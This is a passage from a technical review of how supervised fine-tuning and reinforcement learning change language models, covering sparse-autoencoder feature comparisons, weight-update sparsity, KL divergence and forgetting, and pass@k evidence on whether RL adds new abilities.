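The cosine similarity is (100 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 108, or 0.96. An SAE subtracts a fixed offset before it computes the features. If that removes the 10, the vectors become (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2), and their similarity is 4/8, or 0.5. Fine-tuning switched one feature off and another on, but the first similarity was still high because both vectors contained the 10.

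Something like this may have happened in Chopra's experiment. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a few very large activations can distort the standard measures of how well SAEs work, and that Gemma Scope 2, the SAEs Chopra used, shows the effect.

SAEs can also exaggerate a change. Chopra's SAEs set a feature to zero if it falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a shift from (1.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.1) becomes a shift from (1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1). The similarity drops from 0.98 to 0, although each original value moved by only 0.2. Galichin and colleagues' SAEs keep only the 100 strongest features, and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that small changes can alter which features are kept under such a limit. Low similarity between features therefore shows that the set of active features changed, but only an intervention, like the one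 on refusal, can show that the change affects behaviour.

By Chopra's own similarity measure, refusal training changed the late layer (similarity 0.71) much more than the early one (0.90), as the other tasks did. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise finds the largest changes near the end of OLMo2-32B, a much bigger model. Chopra nevertheless concludes that safety training, unlike the other kinds, mainly disrupts early layers, based on a count of 30 disrupted features in the early layer and 10 in the late one. But the method lists ten features for each unusually disruptive direction of change, so the count mostly reflects that there were three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer.

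### When each description fits

Supervised fine-tuning is better described as reusing old mechanisms when the base model can already do something close to the new task, even if only in another format. The best recent example concerns why language models often give up a correct multiple-choice answer when the user suggests a wrong one. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) traced this behavior to a few attention heads. In three models, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the user's suggestion reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers.

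Most base models often follow hints in plain text. They rarely do so in chat format, but they also rarely answer correctly in that format, so they have few correct answers to give up. Their low rate of hint-following in chat format is therefore weak evidence that assistant training created the habit. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. This raised hint-following in chat format at least to the level of a model trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight attention heads that the team had identified in Meta's own chat version undid 54% to 73% of the switches to the hinted answer. So few examples, with no hints in them, are very unlikely to have built a new hint-following circuit. The finding applies mainly to multiple-choice questions, since these heads have only a modest effect on free-form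 answers.

Fine-tuning is better described as rewiring when the base model does badly at a task and is fine-tuned on that task, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Even then, the evidence points to new connections among mostly existing parts, and the amount of rewiring is uncertain because circuit searches are noisy. None of these studies shows a general procedure forming from random weights, which does happen in the small arithmetic networks.

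The most informative check for a particular model is to find the circuit in the base model and run it alone in the fine-tuned one, as Prakash and colleagues did. If the circuit recovers a high share of the fine-tuned model's performance, such as the 97% found for Vicuna, that is good evidence of reuse. A low share would suggest that the model now relies on other parts, provided that repeated searches on the base model find the same circuit.

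## How do supervised and reinforcement training differ in what they alter and erase?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) can raise the same score, but they tend to differ in how much they move the weights, how they change the features, and how much they damage skills outside the training task.

### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. They found that RL, in which they include preference methods such as DPO, changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, while SFT changed 85% to 94%. The weights RL changed were spread across almost every layer. The team then repeated two of the RL runs, training only those weights and freezing the rest. The new models scored as well as the originals or better,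 and more than 90% of their weights matched those of the originals.

Much of this pattern comes from how computers store the weights, though it looked like evidence that RL edits a small, special part of the network. Most language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A change too small for the format disappears when the computer rounds the weight.

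Take a weight of about 0.02. Near that value, the numbers that bfloat16 can store are about 0.000122 apart, so a weight that starts on one of them has to move more than 0.000061 before it rounds to the next. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003. With Adam, the usual method for turning slopes into steps, a single step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate:

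- After one step the weight has moved 0.000003 and rounds back to its old value.
- After 21 steps in the same direction it has moved 0.000063 and rounds to the next value.
- With a learning rate ten times higher, it gets there in three steps.

Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where steps too small to change the 16-bit weights can add up. If the steps mostly cancel out, the 16-bit weight never changes. Miahi and Belilovsky found that at each step about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same. Their RL runs became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. SFT usually uses higher rates, so part of the contrast between the two methods comes from step size.

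*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted the changed weights again. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated any difference below 0.00001 as no change, but a fixed cutoff is unreliable because the gaps between bfloat16 numbers grow with the size of the weight. Using a test that allows for this, the researchers found that SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged and RL left 36% to 92%. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity in RL disappeared. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) removed it entirely by training in 32-bit numbers, and the resulting models performed just as well. The contrast between SFT and RL also has exceptions, since *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists one SFT model with 60% of its weights unchanged and one RL model with only 47%.

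RL also tends to change weights in certain places in the network, which rounding alone doesn't explain. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained with RL from the same base model, using different data and algorithms. Of the weights that at least one of two runs changed in a typical weight matrix, both runs changed 58%, compared with 43% if the changes had been scattered at random. The extra overlap vanished when the researchers rotated parts of the base model's coordinate system without changing its outputs. These places therefore depend on how the base model happens to store its procedures.

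Two training runs can change the same weights in different directions. If one run adds 1 to each of two weights, and another adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second, both runs change the same weights, but their updates are perpendicular. Wu and colleagues found that updates from separate RL runs were nearly perpendicular in every layer. Merging two RL models produced a model that scored lower on school mathematics than the average of the two models' scores, while merging two SFT models produced one that scored higher than their average.

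### Is there a special set of weights?

RL does not seem to depend on a particular small set of weights. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) chose 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest and ran RL. They did this with 20 random subsets that had almost no weights in common, and nearly all of them matched or beat full training on mathematics problems and on sorting names alphabetically. Performance held up down to about 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%.

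The models were small, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and the team had to raise the learning rate a hundredfold to train so few of the weights. More runs collapsed than with full training. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) reports weaker results for random subsets. Before any RL, the researchers used a measure called Fisher information to select the weights that most affect the model's output probabilities. Training just 0.1% of the weights, chosen this way, gave 85% of the improvement from full training on a mathematics test. Random subsets did clearly worse at every size they tried. Differences in learning rate may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

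Together, these experiments suggest that changes to many different sets of weights can each produce the same improvement, though some sets do so more easily. The weights that changed are therefore a poor guide to where a model stores a skill.

### How much behaviour a weight change buys

Counting changed weights also ignores what the changes do. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measures this with a quantity called leverage:

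leverage = effect of the training update on the outputs / average effect of random updates of the same size

The effect is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, averaged over a fixed set of web, chat, math and code text. Shiromani calculates it for a very small step in the direction of the update. A leverage of 1 means training changed the outputs only as much as random noise of the same size would have.

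The table gives the values for several families of open models. The middle column is the size of the update as a share of the overall size of the weights.

| Stage | Size of weight change | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining (long stretches) | 37–38% | 0.78–0.95 |
| SFT | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| RL directly from the pretrained model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| DPO | about 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 |

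To see what this means for behaviour, suppose that SFT moves a model's weights by 15% with a leverage of 5.5, and that RL moves the same model's weights by 0.1% with a leverage of 700. SFT has moved the weights 150 times as far. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so random updates of these sizes would differ in effect by a factor of 22,500. The actual updates differ by 22,500 × 5.5/700, or about 180. SFT still changes the outputs more, but the gap is over a hundred times smaller than the distances suggest. (A 15% change is too large for the formula to be accurate, so this is only a rough guide.)

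A method's leverage can change with how far training moves the weights and with details of the recipe. In Shiromani's own training runs, the leverage of SFT fell quickly as the weights moved further from their starting point, and that of DPO usually fell too, while that of RL stayed roughly level. The SFT stage in the table moved the weights at least a hundred times as far as the RL stage. When Shiromani compared released RL updates with an SFT run on a different model of similar size, at equal distances, the RL updates had only 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage. Most of the hundredfold gap in leverage in the table therefore seems to come from how far each stage moved the weights. One released DPO recipe had five to six times the leverage of a plain one, and training without a 32-bit copy of the weights cut leverage by up to a factor of seven.

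Even so, a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. An auditor who knew only that an update had moved a model's weights by a thousandth would have little basis for deciding whether it was safe to skip testing the new version.

### What happens to the features

We cannot tell from the number and size of weight changes which concepts or functions training altered. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes by training SFT and RL versions of the same base models on the same mathematics data. The SFT models imitated full solutions from a teacher model, while the RL models received a reward based on the final answer.

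The team compared the models using crosscoders. Each feature in a crosscoder's shared dictionary has a separate set of output weights for each model, which show how much the feature contributes to that model's activations. The base and trained models share a feature if it contributes equally to both, but training probably introduced the feature if nearly all its weight is on the trained model's side.

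The base model and the trained model shared most features, whether the training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). SFT also produced many features that were almost exclusive to the new model, and it left some that only the base model used. RL produced few of either kind. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern.

Shi and colleagues also tracked features during training by listing the 50 most specific to the trained model at each of five checkpoints per method. With SFT, many of the same features stayed on the list from early on, whereas successive RL lists had almost nothing in common until near the end. Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT settles on its new features quickly while RL keeps reorganising them. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of the final models, because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder and, as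 the researchers point out, separately trained crosscoders can learn different features. RL also creates few strongly specific features, so many candidates for its top 50 may be nearly tied, and small errors could then change which ones make the list.

The models' scores differed much more clearly. All the training was on mathematics, so the last two tests in this table measure side effects:

| Model and test | Base | After SFT | After RL |
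|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics (MATH500) | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions (SciQ) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science questions (SciQ) | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |

On SciQ, Qwen3-4B lost 26.7 points after SFT and gained 11 after RL. Some of the gains from RL may have little to do with knowledge. On the common-sense test, which has five options per question, the base Qwen3-4B scored 20.1%, about what guessing would produce. RL may have taught it to give its answers in a format that could be scored. The 7B model already did well on that test, and RL left its score about the same while SFT cut it by more than half.

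The team then searched for features that cause the improvement on other tasks. They looked at questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, and picked out the features that were much more active in the RL model. Fifty features met this standard on all five non-mathematical tests for Qwen3-4B, and 16 did for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of these questions. Setting them to a high value in the base models made those models answer 12.5% to 56% of these questions correctly.

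These numbers are less impressive than they look because the team used only questions that the RL model had answered correctly and the base model had answered incorrectly. Any disturbance could only lower the RL model's score and could only raise the base model's. On a question with four options, replacing a wrong answer with one of the other three at random gives the right answer a third of the time. For Qwen3-4B, the gains on the five tests were 36%, 36%, 21%, 38% and 33%. The 56% gain for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ is harder to explain by chance. Shi and colleagues also report effects in the same direction on two tests that they had not used to choose the features. Steering the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to the features they selected.

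### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Researchers call the loss of earlier skills during new training catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train dozens of versions of a three-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They then tested the versions on unrelated benchmarks. As the RL versions improved at the new task, their scores on the unrelated benchmarks barely changed. The SFT versions could improve about as much, but only if their scores on those benchmarks fell.

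Shenfeld and colleagues argue that how much a model forgets depends on how far its answers to the new task have moved from the base model's, measured by KL divergence. They also argue that RL tends to find the solutions to a new task that are closest to the original model, a principle they call RL's Razor.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a question has two right answers, X and Y, and the base model gives X 45% of the time, Y 5% of the time and a wrong answer the other 50%. RL samples from the model, so it mostly sees and rewards X. In the ideal case it removes the wrong answer and keeps X and Y in their original proportions, giving 90% and 10%. Now suppose the examples for SFT all happen to use Y. SFT then pushes the model towards giving Y every time. Both models are always right, but their distances from the base model differ:

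- KL after RL: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.69
- KL after SFT: 1 × ln(1/0.05) = 3.00

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, RL with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the perfect solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting point, even without an explicit KL penalty.

They tested the link to forgetting most thoroughly in a very small network. The network learned to recognise pictures of clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. The team then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). The size of the weight change did much worse, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on how they measured it, and changes in the activations reached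 at most 0.55. (The 0.96 is for KL divergence with the old and new models swapped. The version used in the example above scored 0.93.)

The best evidence that the distance matters more than the algorithm comes from a further test on the digit task, where the team could work out which set of correct labels would move the network least. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did.

The 0.96 applies only to this small network. For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71, and other teams have found a weaker relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and RL on Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion weights and also found that RL causes much less forgetting. After training on number puzzles, for example, an 8B Llama model gained 25.5 points on the puzzles with SFT but lost an average of 36.4 on other tasks. With RL,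 it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which squares to 0.27, the closest equivalent to Shenfeld and colleagues' R².

Pooling the tasks probably weakened this correlation, because the KL values for the number puzzles were often more than ten times those for the other tasks. A single straight line through all the results would fit badly even if KL predicted forgetting well within each task. Within tasks, KL correctly separated RL from SFT, but it was much worse at comparing SFT on another model's answers with SFT on the original model's own. In four of the six comparisons that Chen and colleagues list, the version with the larger KL divergence forgot less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one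 dataset and often a negative one on another, but with only six results for each model and task.

KL divergence is therefore a useful warning sign when two training runs on the same task differ greatly, but it is not precise enough to replace tests of the skills a developer wants to keep.

### Why RL usually forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both attribute RL's advantage to its use of the model's current answers, known as on-policy data. They ruled out several other explanations by changing one part of training at a time. Chen and colleagues found that dropping the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. A simpler RL algorithm, without GRPO's comparison of answers within a group, learned less but also forgot little. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, without pushing it away from wrong ones, and it forgot roughly as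 little as with GRPO. When they instead added wrong answers to training on fixed examples, the model forgot roughly as much as with SFT.

SFT on a model's own answers limits forgetting only if the answers are fairly recent. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SFT on answers that the model wrote before training began still caused severe forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then scored lower on the new task.

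On-policy data may not be enough to prevent forgetting in every setting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used RL to teach one task after another to models that control robots from images and instructions. The models forgot little when on-policy RL was combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA, which trains small added matrices. Removing any of the three brought catastrophic forgetting back.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for an explanation in the model's circuits. They trained a three-billion-weight Qwen model on science questions and searched for the attention heads it used to answer them. After RL, the circuit contained about 68% of the heads in the base model's circuit, compared with 52% after SFT. The RL model also forgot less, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the base model's, which goes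 against RL's Razor.

However, the 52% overlap after SFT is barely above chance. The circuit found after SFT contained 46% of all the heads in the model, and a random set of that size would include about 46% of the base circuit. For RL, chance would give about 51%. Either SFT replaced most of the circuit or the search is too noisy to find the same heads twice. Repeating the search on the unchanged base model would help settle which. The RL model started from the SFT model, so if the result is right, RL restored heads that SFT had displaced. The study covers only one model and one task.

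A model's score can fall even if training hasn't erased the skill. When Jain and colleagues removed a few neurons from their small networks, the networks could count the old letter again. Something similar may be true of the 8B Llama model that Chen and colleagues trained on number puzzles. After SFT, the share of its chat answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, while after RL it was 42.0%. The SFT model may have scored zero because it treated every request like a number puzzle, in which case a little retraining, or even a different prompt, might restore its ability to hold a conversation.

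### Forgetting during RL

RL can also lose skills on the very task it is training, and the average score can hide this. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, track the success rate on each problem separately and split the overall gain into two parts:

net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss

The attained gain is the average rise from each problem's starting success rate to its highest rate so far. The unrecovered loss is the average fall from that highest rate to the current rate.

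The losses arise because the training signal changes as the model learns, even when the set of problems stays fixed. In GRPO, a problem contributes nothing once all the sampled answers to it are right, so updates for other problems can gradually undo what the model learned from it. If the model starts making occasional mistakes on that problem, the signal returns and the model can recover. If it stops finding any right answer, the signal disappears and the model may lose the skill permanently.

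To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT. One copy of the model saw the answers in their original order and another saw them shuffled. These are the results for a three-billion-weight Qwen model on competition mathematics:

| | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Attained gain | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| Unrecovered loss | 7.9 | 3.6 |
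| Final score, one attempt | 23.2 | 26.0 |
| Problems solved within 64 attempts | 51.9 | 59.4 |

The original order reached higher peaks but lost about half of its gains. It caused more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and task, although the final score was lower in only four. The number of problems solved within 64 attempts was lower in five, which is relevant to whether RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve at all.

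Shuffling isn't possible during real RL because the later answers don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead mixed in successful answers from earlier in the run, a method called replay. In RL itself, replay reduced forgetting and made success rates on individual problems steadier, and final scores were about the same or higher.

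## Does reinforcement learning add ability or make existing ability more reliable?

A base model might solve a problem once in 200 attempts, then solve it nearly every time after reinforcement learning (RL). Some researchers think RL with checked answers mostly makes a model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally, which they call sharpening. Others think RL can also teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, which they call expansion, if developers run it for long enough or choose the training problems well.

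Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so every answer is in principle within a base model's reach. RL therefore can't make an impossible answer possible, but it might raise an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in two, which most people would call a new ability. Researchers usually test for new abilities by comparing the pass@k of the base and RL-trained models, with k in the hundreds or thousands.

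### The pass@k crossover

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its RL version by about nine points at 128 attempts. Over one training run, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

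Some of the base models' successes could be lucky guesses, but luck doesn't explain the crossover. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that many attempts will produce accidental right answers when few answers are possible. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the right answers to problems that the models rarely solved. They found that the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics, and for 5 of 6 in AIME, a hard American contest. The programming results showed the same pattern, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes a set of tests.

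Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave a high probability to the RL models' solutions, and they argue that the base model would therefore already write such solutions. This evidence is more limited because it comes from two AIME problems.

In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning adds ability. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. They also periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty, so that the penalty did not hold the model near its starting point. Wu and colleagues tested the resulting models on 3,404 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. The later version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve.

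The results varied widely between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, the long training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the models from before and after training both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts, so the training made an existing ability more reliable. On three other puzzles, the RL model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. On a task about counting legs, the RL model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the earlier model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40%.

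If a model solves a question only once in several thousand attempts, that question can appear as a gain or a loss by chance. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so 175 losses against 48 gains is a real imbalance. Long training expanded what the model could do on some tasks, most of them outside mathematics, and narrowed it on more.

### How secure is the crossover?

Small tests can make the crossover look firmer than it is. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compared a 14-billion-weight Qwen model before and after 200 steps of RL. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had only 30 problems, so the fall is from 20 problems solved to 19. A model with a 1 in 64 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 64 attempts 37% of the time, so losing one problem is weak evidence of a real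 change. The trained model also failed to solve any of the ten problems that the base model never solved, which is slightly more informative. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result, but accepts that 30 problems can't give a precise estimate and that the ProRL recipe might behave differently.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) applied a stricter standard to nine public RL models. A crossover counted only if the data showed both a lead at small k and a deficit at large k on the same problems, after accounting for the overlap in attempts used to calculate results at neighbouring values of k. At the usual limits on answer length, only one model met this standard, narrowly, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested.

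Answer length turned out to matter a great deal. If a model reaches the limit before giving its answer, the checker marks it wrong, and base models run out of room more often. Yang tested one 1.5-billion-weight model, DeepScaleR, on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

| Limit (tokens) | Base answers cut off | RL answers cut off | Crossover within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
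| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible, but could be noise |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Statistically supported |

A tight limit makes the RL model look better relative to its base model, and in this case it hid a real crossover, where the base model overtook the RL model. Yang then collected 1,060 new competition problems and used the longest limit. Two 1.5-billion-weight RL models fell behind their base model between about 11 and 63 attempts. The results did not support a loss for two 7-billion-weight models.

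Yang also found that RL affects equally hard problems very differently. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Most hard problems became easier on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the RL model converged on a single wrong answer. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the RL model usually failed to finish it correctly.

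A hypothetical example shows how this split produces a crossover. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and RL raises its success rate on the first to 7% but cuts its success rate on the second to 0.01%.

- With one attempt, the average success rate rises from 1% to about 3.5%.
- With 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance on each problem. The RL model is almost certain to solve the first but has only a 2.5% chance on the second, for an average of 51%.

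The RL model is better at the first problem, yet its pass@256 has fallen by 41 points. A drop in pass@k therefore shows that training made the model worse at some problems, but training may still have improved it on others.

### Why an unsolved problem gives no signal

One reason to expect ordinary RL to sharpen existing ability is that GRPO gets no signal from a problem when all the sampled answers are wrong. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 57% chance of containing at least one right answer. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is 0.8%. GRPO therefore rarely gets a signal from the hardest problems, where the model most needs a new method.

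The model can still improve on these problems if something it learns from easier ones carries over. A curriculum is meant to make this happen by training the model on problems near the limit of what it can do, then on harder ones as it improves.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried this on five models with seven or eight billion weights. In each of three rounds, they had the model attempt every training problem 256 times and sorted the problems by how soon it succeeded. They picked 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, ten it barely solved and ten it narrowly failed to solve, and briefly trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to them. They then trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

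Training with the curriculum raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL without the curriculum lowered it by 0.5. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting each model's failures separately, and the curriculum versions solved 226 of these. The total unsolved fell only to 350, so the curriculum versions must also have failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved.

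This is fairly good evidence that the whole curriculum expands what a model can do, but weaker evidence about the contribution of RL. Training on the stronger teacher model's solutions is a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found raises pass@k well above the base model's. Cai and colleagues compared the curriculum with the base models and with ordinary RL, so their main results can't separate the effect of the solutions from the effect of the subsequent RL.

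The starting scores are also strangely low. Two of the newer models, one of them already trained for long reasoning, solved only 15.2% and 20.3% of a standard mathematics test in one attempt, less than half the score of the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cut-off answers or formatting errors may have lowered their scores, and training that fixed those problems would raise pass@256 as well.

Other changes to the recipe can also produce expansion without a teacher. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the usual objective and reports higher pass@k than the base model in seven of eight combinations of model and test. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to a model partway through pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, whereas RL after supervised fine-tuning only sharpened the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*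 (2026) presents a theory in which a model picks a strategy and then carries it out, much like the invented model with procedures A and B, and proves that RL can either widen or narrow the range of problems solved. These results suggest that sharpening is common with current recipes but not inherent to RL.

### What changed inside one small model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the change in the model's features. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and compared 13 checkpoints, including the starting model. Because separately trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn different features, their method, Fixed-SAE Track, trains one SAE per layer on activations pooled from all 13 checkpoints and then freezes it. Each feature then stands for the same direction throughout training, and its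 drift is easy to define:

drift = average activation at the last checkpoint − average activation in the starting model

The features changed gradually, and most of the change was in about ten of the 12,288. The largest drift near the output was nearly five times the largest drift in an early layer. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic signs, the markers around formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. The features that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting text. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

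This suggests that the model mostly learned to lay out its answers differently. To check, Du and colleagues measured both strict accuracy, which requires the right answer inside the marker that the reward program looks for, and lenient accuracy, which requires only the right answer. In one case the starting model correctly answered 7 but left out the marker, so the answer counted only toward lenient accuracy.

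They then steered the starting model by adding the directions of the strengthened features to its activations, with no further training:

| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering matched the trained model on all three measures, while random directions had no comparable effect. The strict score is roughly the lenient score times the share of answers with the marker. If RL had changed only that share, strict accuracy would have been about 14.7% (27.5% × 53.3%), not far below the 17.5% it reached. Someone who looked only at the strict score, which more than tripled, might have concluded that the model had become much better at mathematics.

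The match between steering and RL is less exact than it looks. The published confidence intervals imply that the test had 120 problems, so steering's 19.2% is 23 correct answers and RL's 17.5% is 21. The steered result is also the best from four steering strengths, the strongest of which reduced strict accuracy to zero. Du and colleagues say steering recovers about 80% of RL's gain, but in this table it recovers slightly more than 100%.

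Longer training had a larger effect. The team restarted where progress had apparently stopped and trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, up from 30.0%, a modest gain that formatting can't explain, and 98.3% of answers had the marker. Their table labels the 30.0% as the base model's accuracy, so the gain of about 11 points probably covers all of the training, not just the extra steps.

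An experiment that added worked examples to the prompt supports the same view. On school mathematics, the examples raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that RL achieved without examples. On the harder MATH-500 test, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, about a third of the gain from RL, which reached 61.4%.

Du and colleagues also found a small set of features that the RL model needs for arithmetic. Removing them cut lenient accuracy on school mathematics from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. Adding the arithmetic features to the base model recovered only 6 points of the roughly 34-point gain from RL. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the RL model but faded in the base model. RL may have taught the model to keep a computation going, which adding a constant direction can't reproduce.

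Even so, the base model's shortfall was mostly in reliability. The team found 29 school problems that a related mathematics model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but that its RL version got right. When the base model made 64 random attempts at each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

The method can miss some changes. The main drift measurements use the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, so they may favour layout features. The SAE leaves about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a new reasoning feature could be in that half. The same kinds of formatting feature grew stronger in models with three and seven billion weights, but tests of what the features cause gave clear results only in the smallest model.

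### A few tokens can redirect an answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a base model with its RL-trained version token by token. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They then had the base model generate the answers, but used the RL model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This happened at about 4% of positions.

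| How the base model wrote its answers | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| With "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| With "Alright", then its own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| With the RL model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| (RL model on its own) | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The inserted tokens recovered 90.5% of RL's single-attempt gain. The word "Alright", which the RL model usually begins with, recovered 35% alone. Later insertions added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own most likely tokens in those places gave less than a third of that benefit.

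The 4% figure can understate how much RL changed the procedure. The answers in this experiment averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 interventions per answer, and each one becomes part of the text that the base model continues from. If an inserted word begins a check for double-counting, the base model may carry out the whole check itself, and the tokens it writes there are counted as its own. With the insertions, the base model's answers became almost twice as long as usual and nearly as long as the RL model's.

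The 4% also counts only differences in the chosen token. The RL model processed the entire answer, and its internal computation could differ from the base model's even where both chose the same token. The timing of the differences seems hard to imitate. The RL model writes "Wait" far more often than the base model, but when the team forced the base model to write it at fixed kinds of places, its score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

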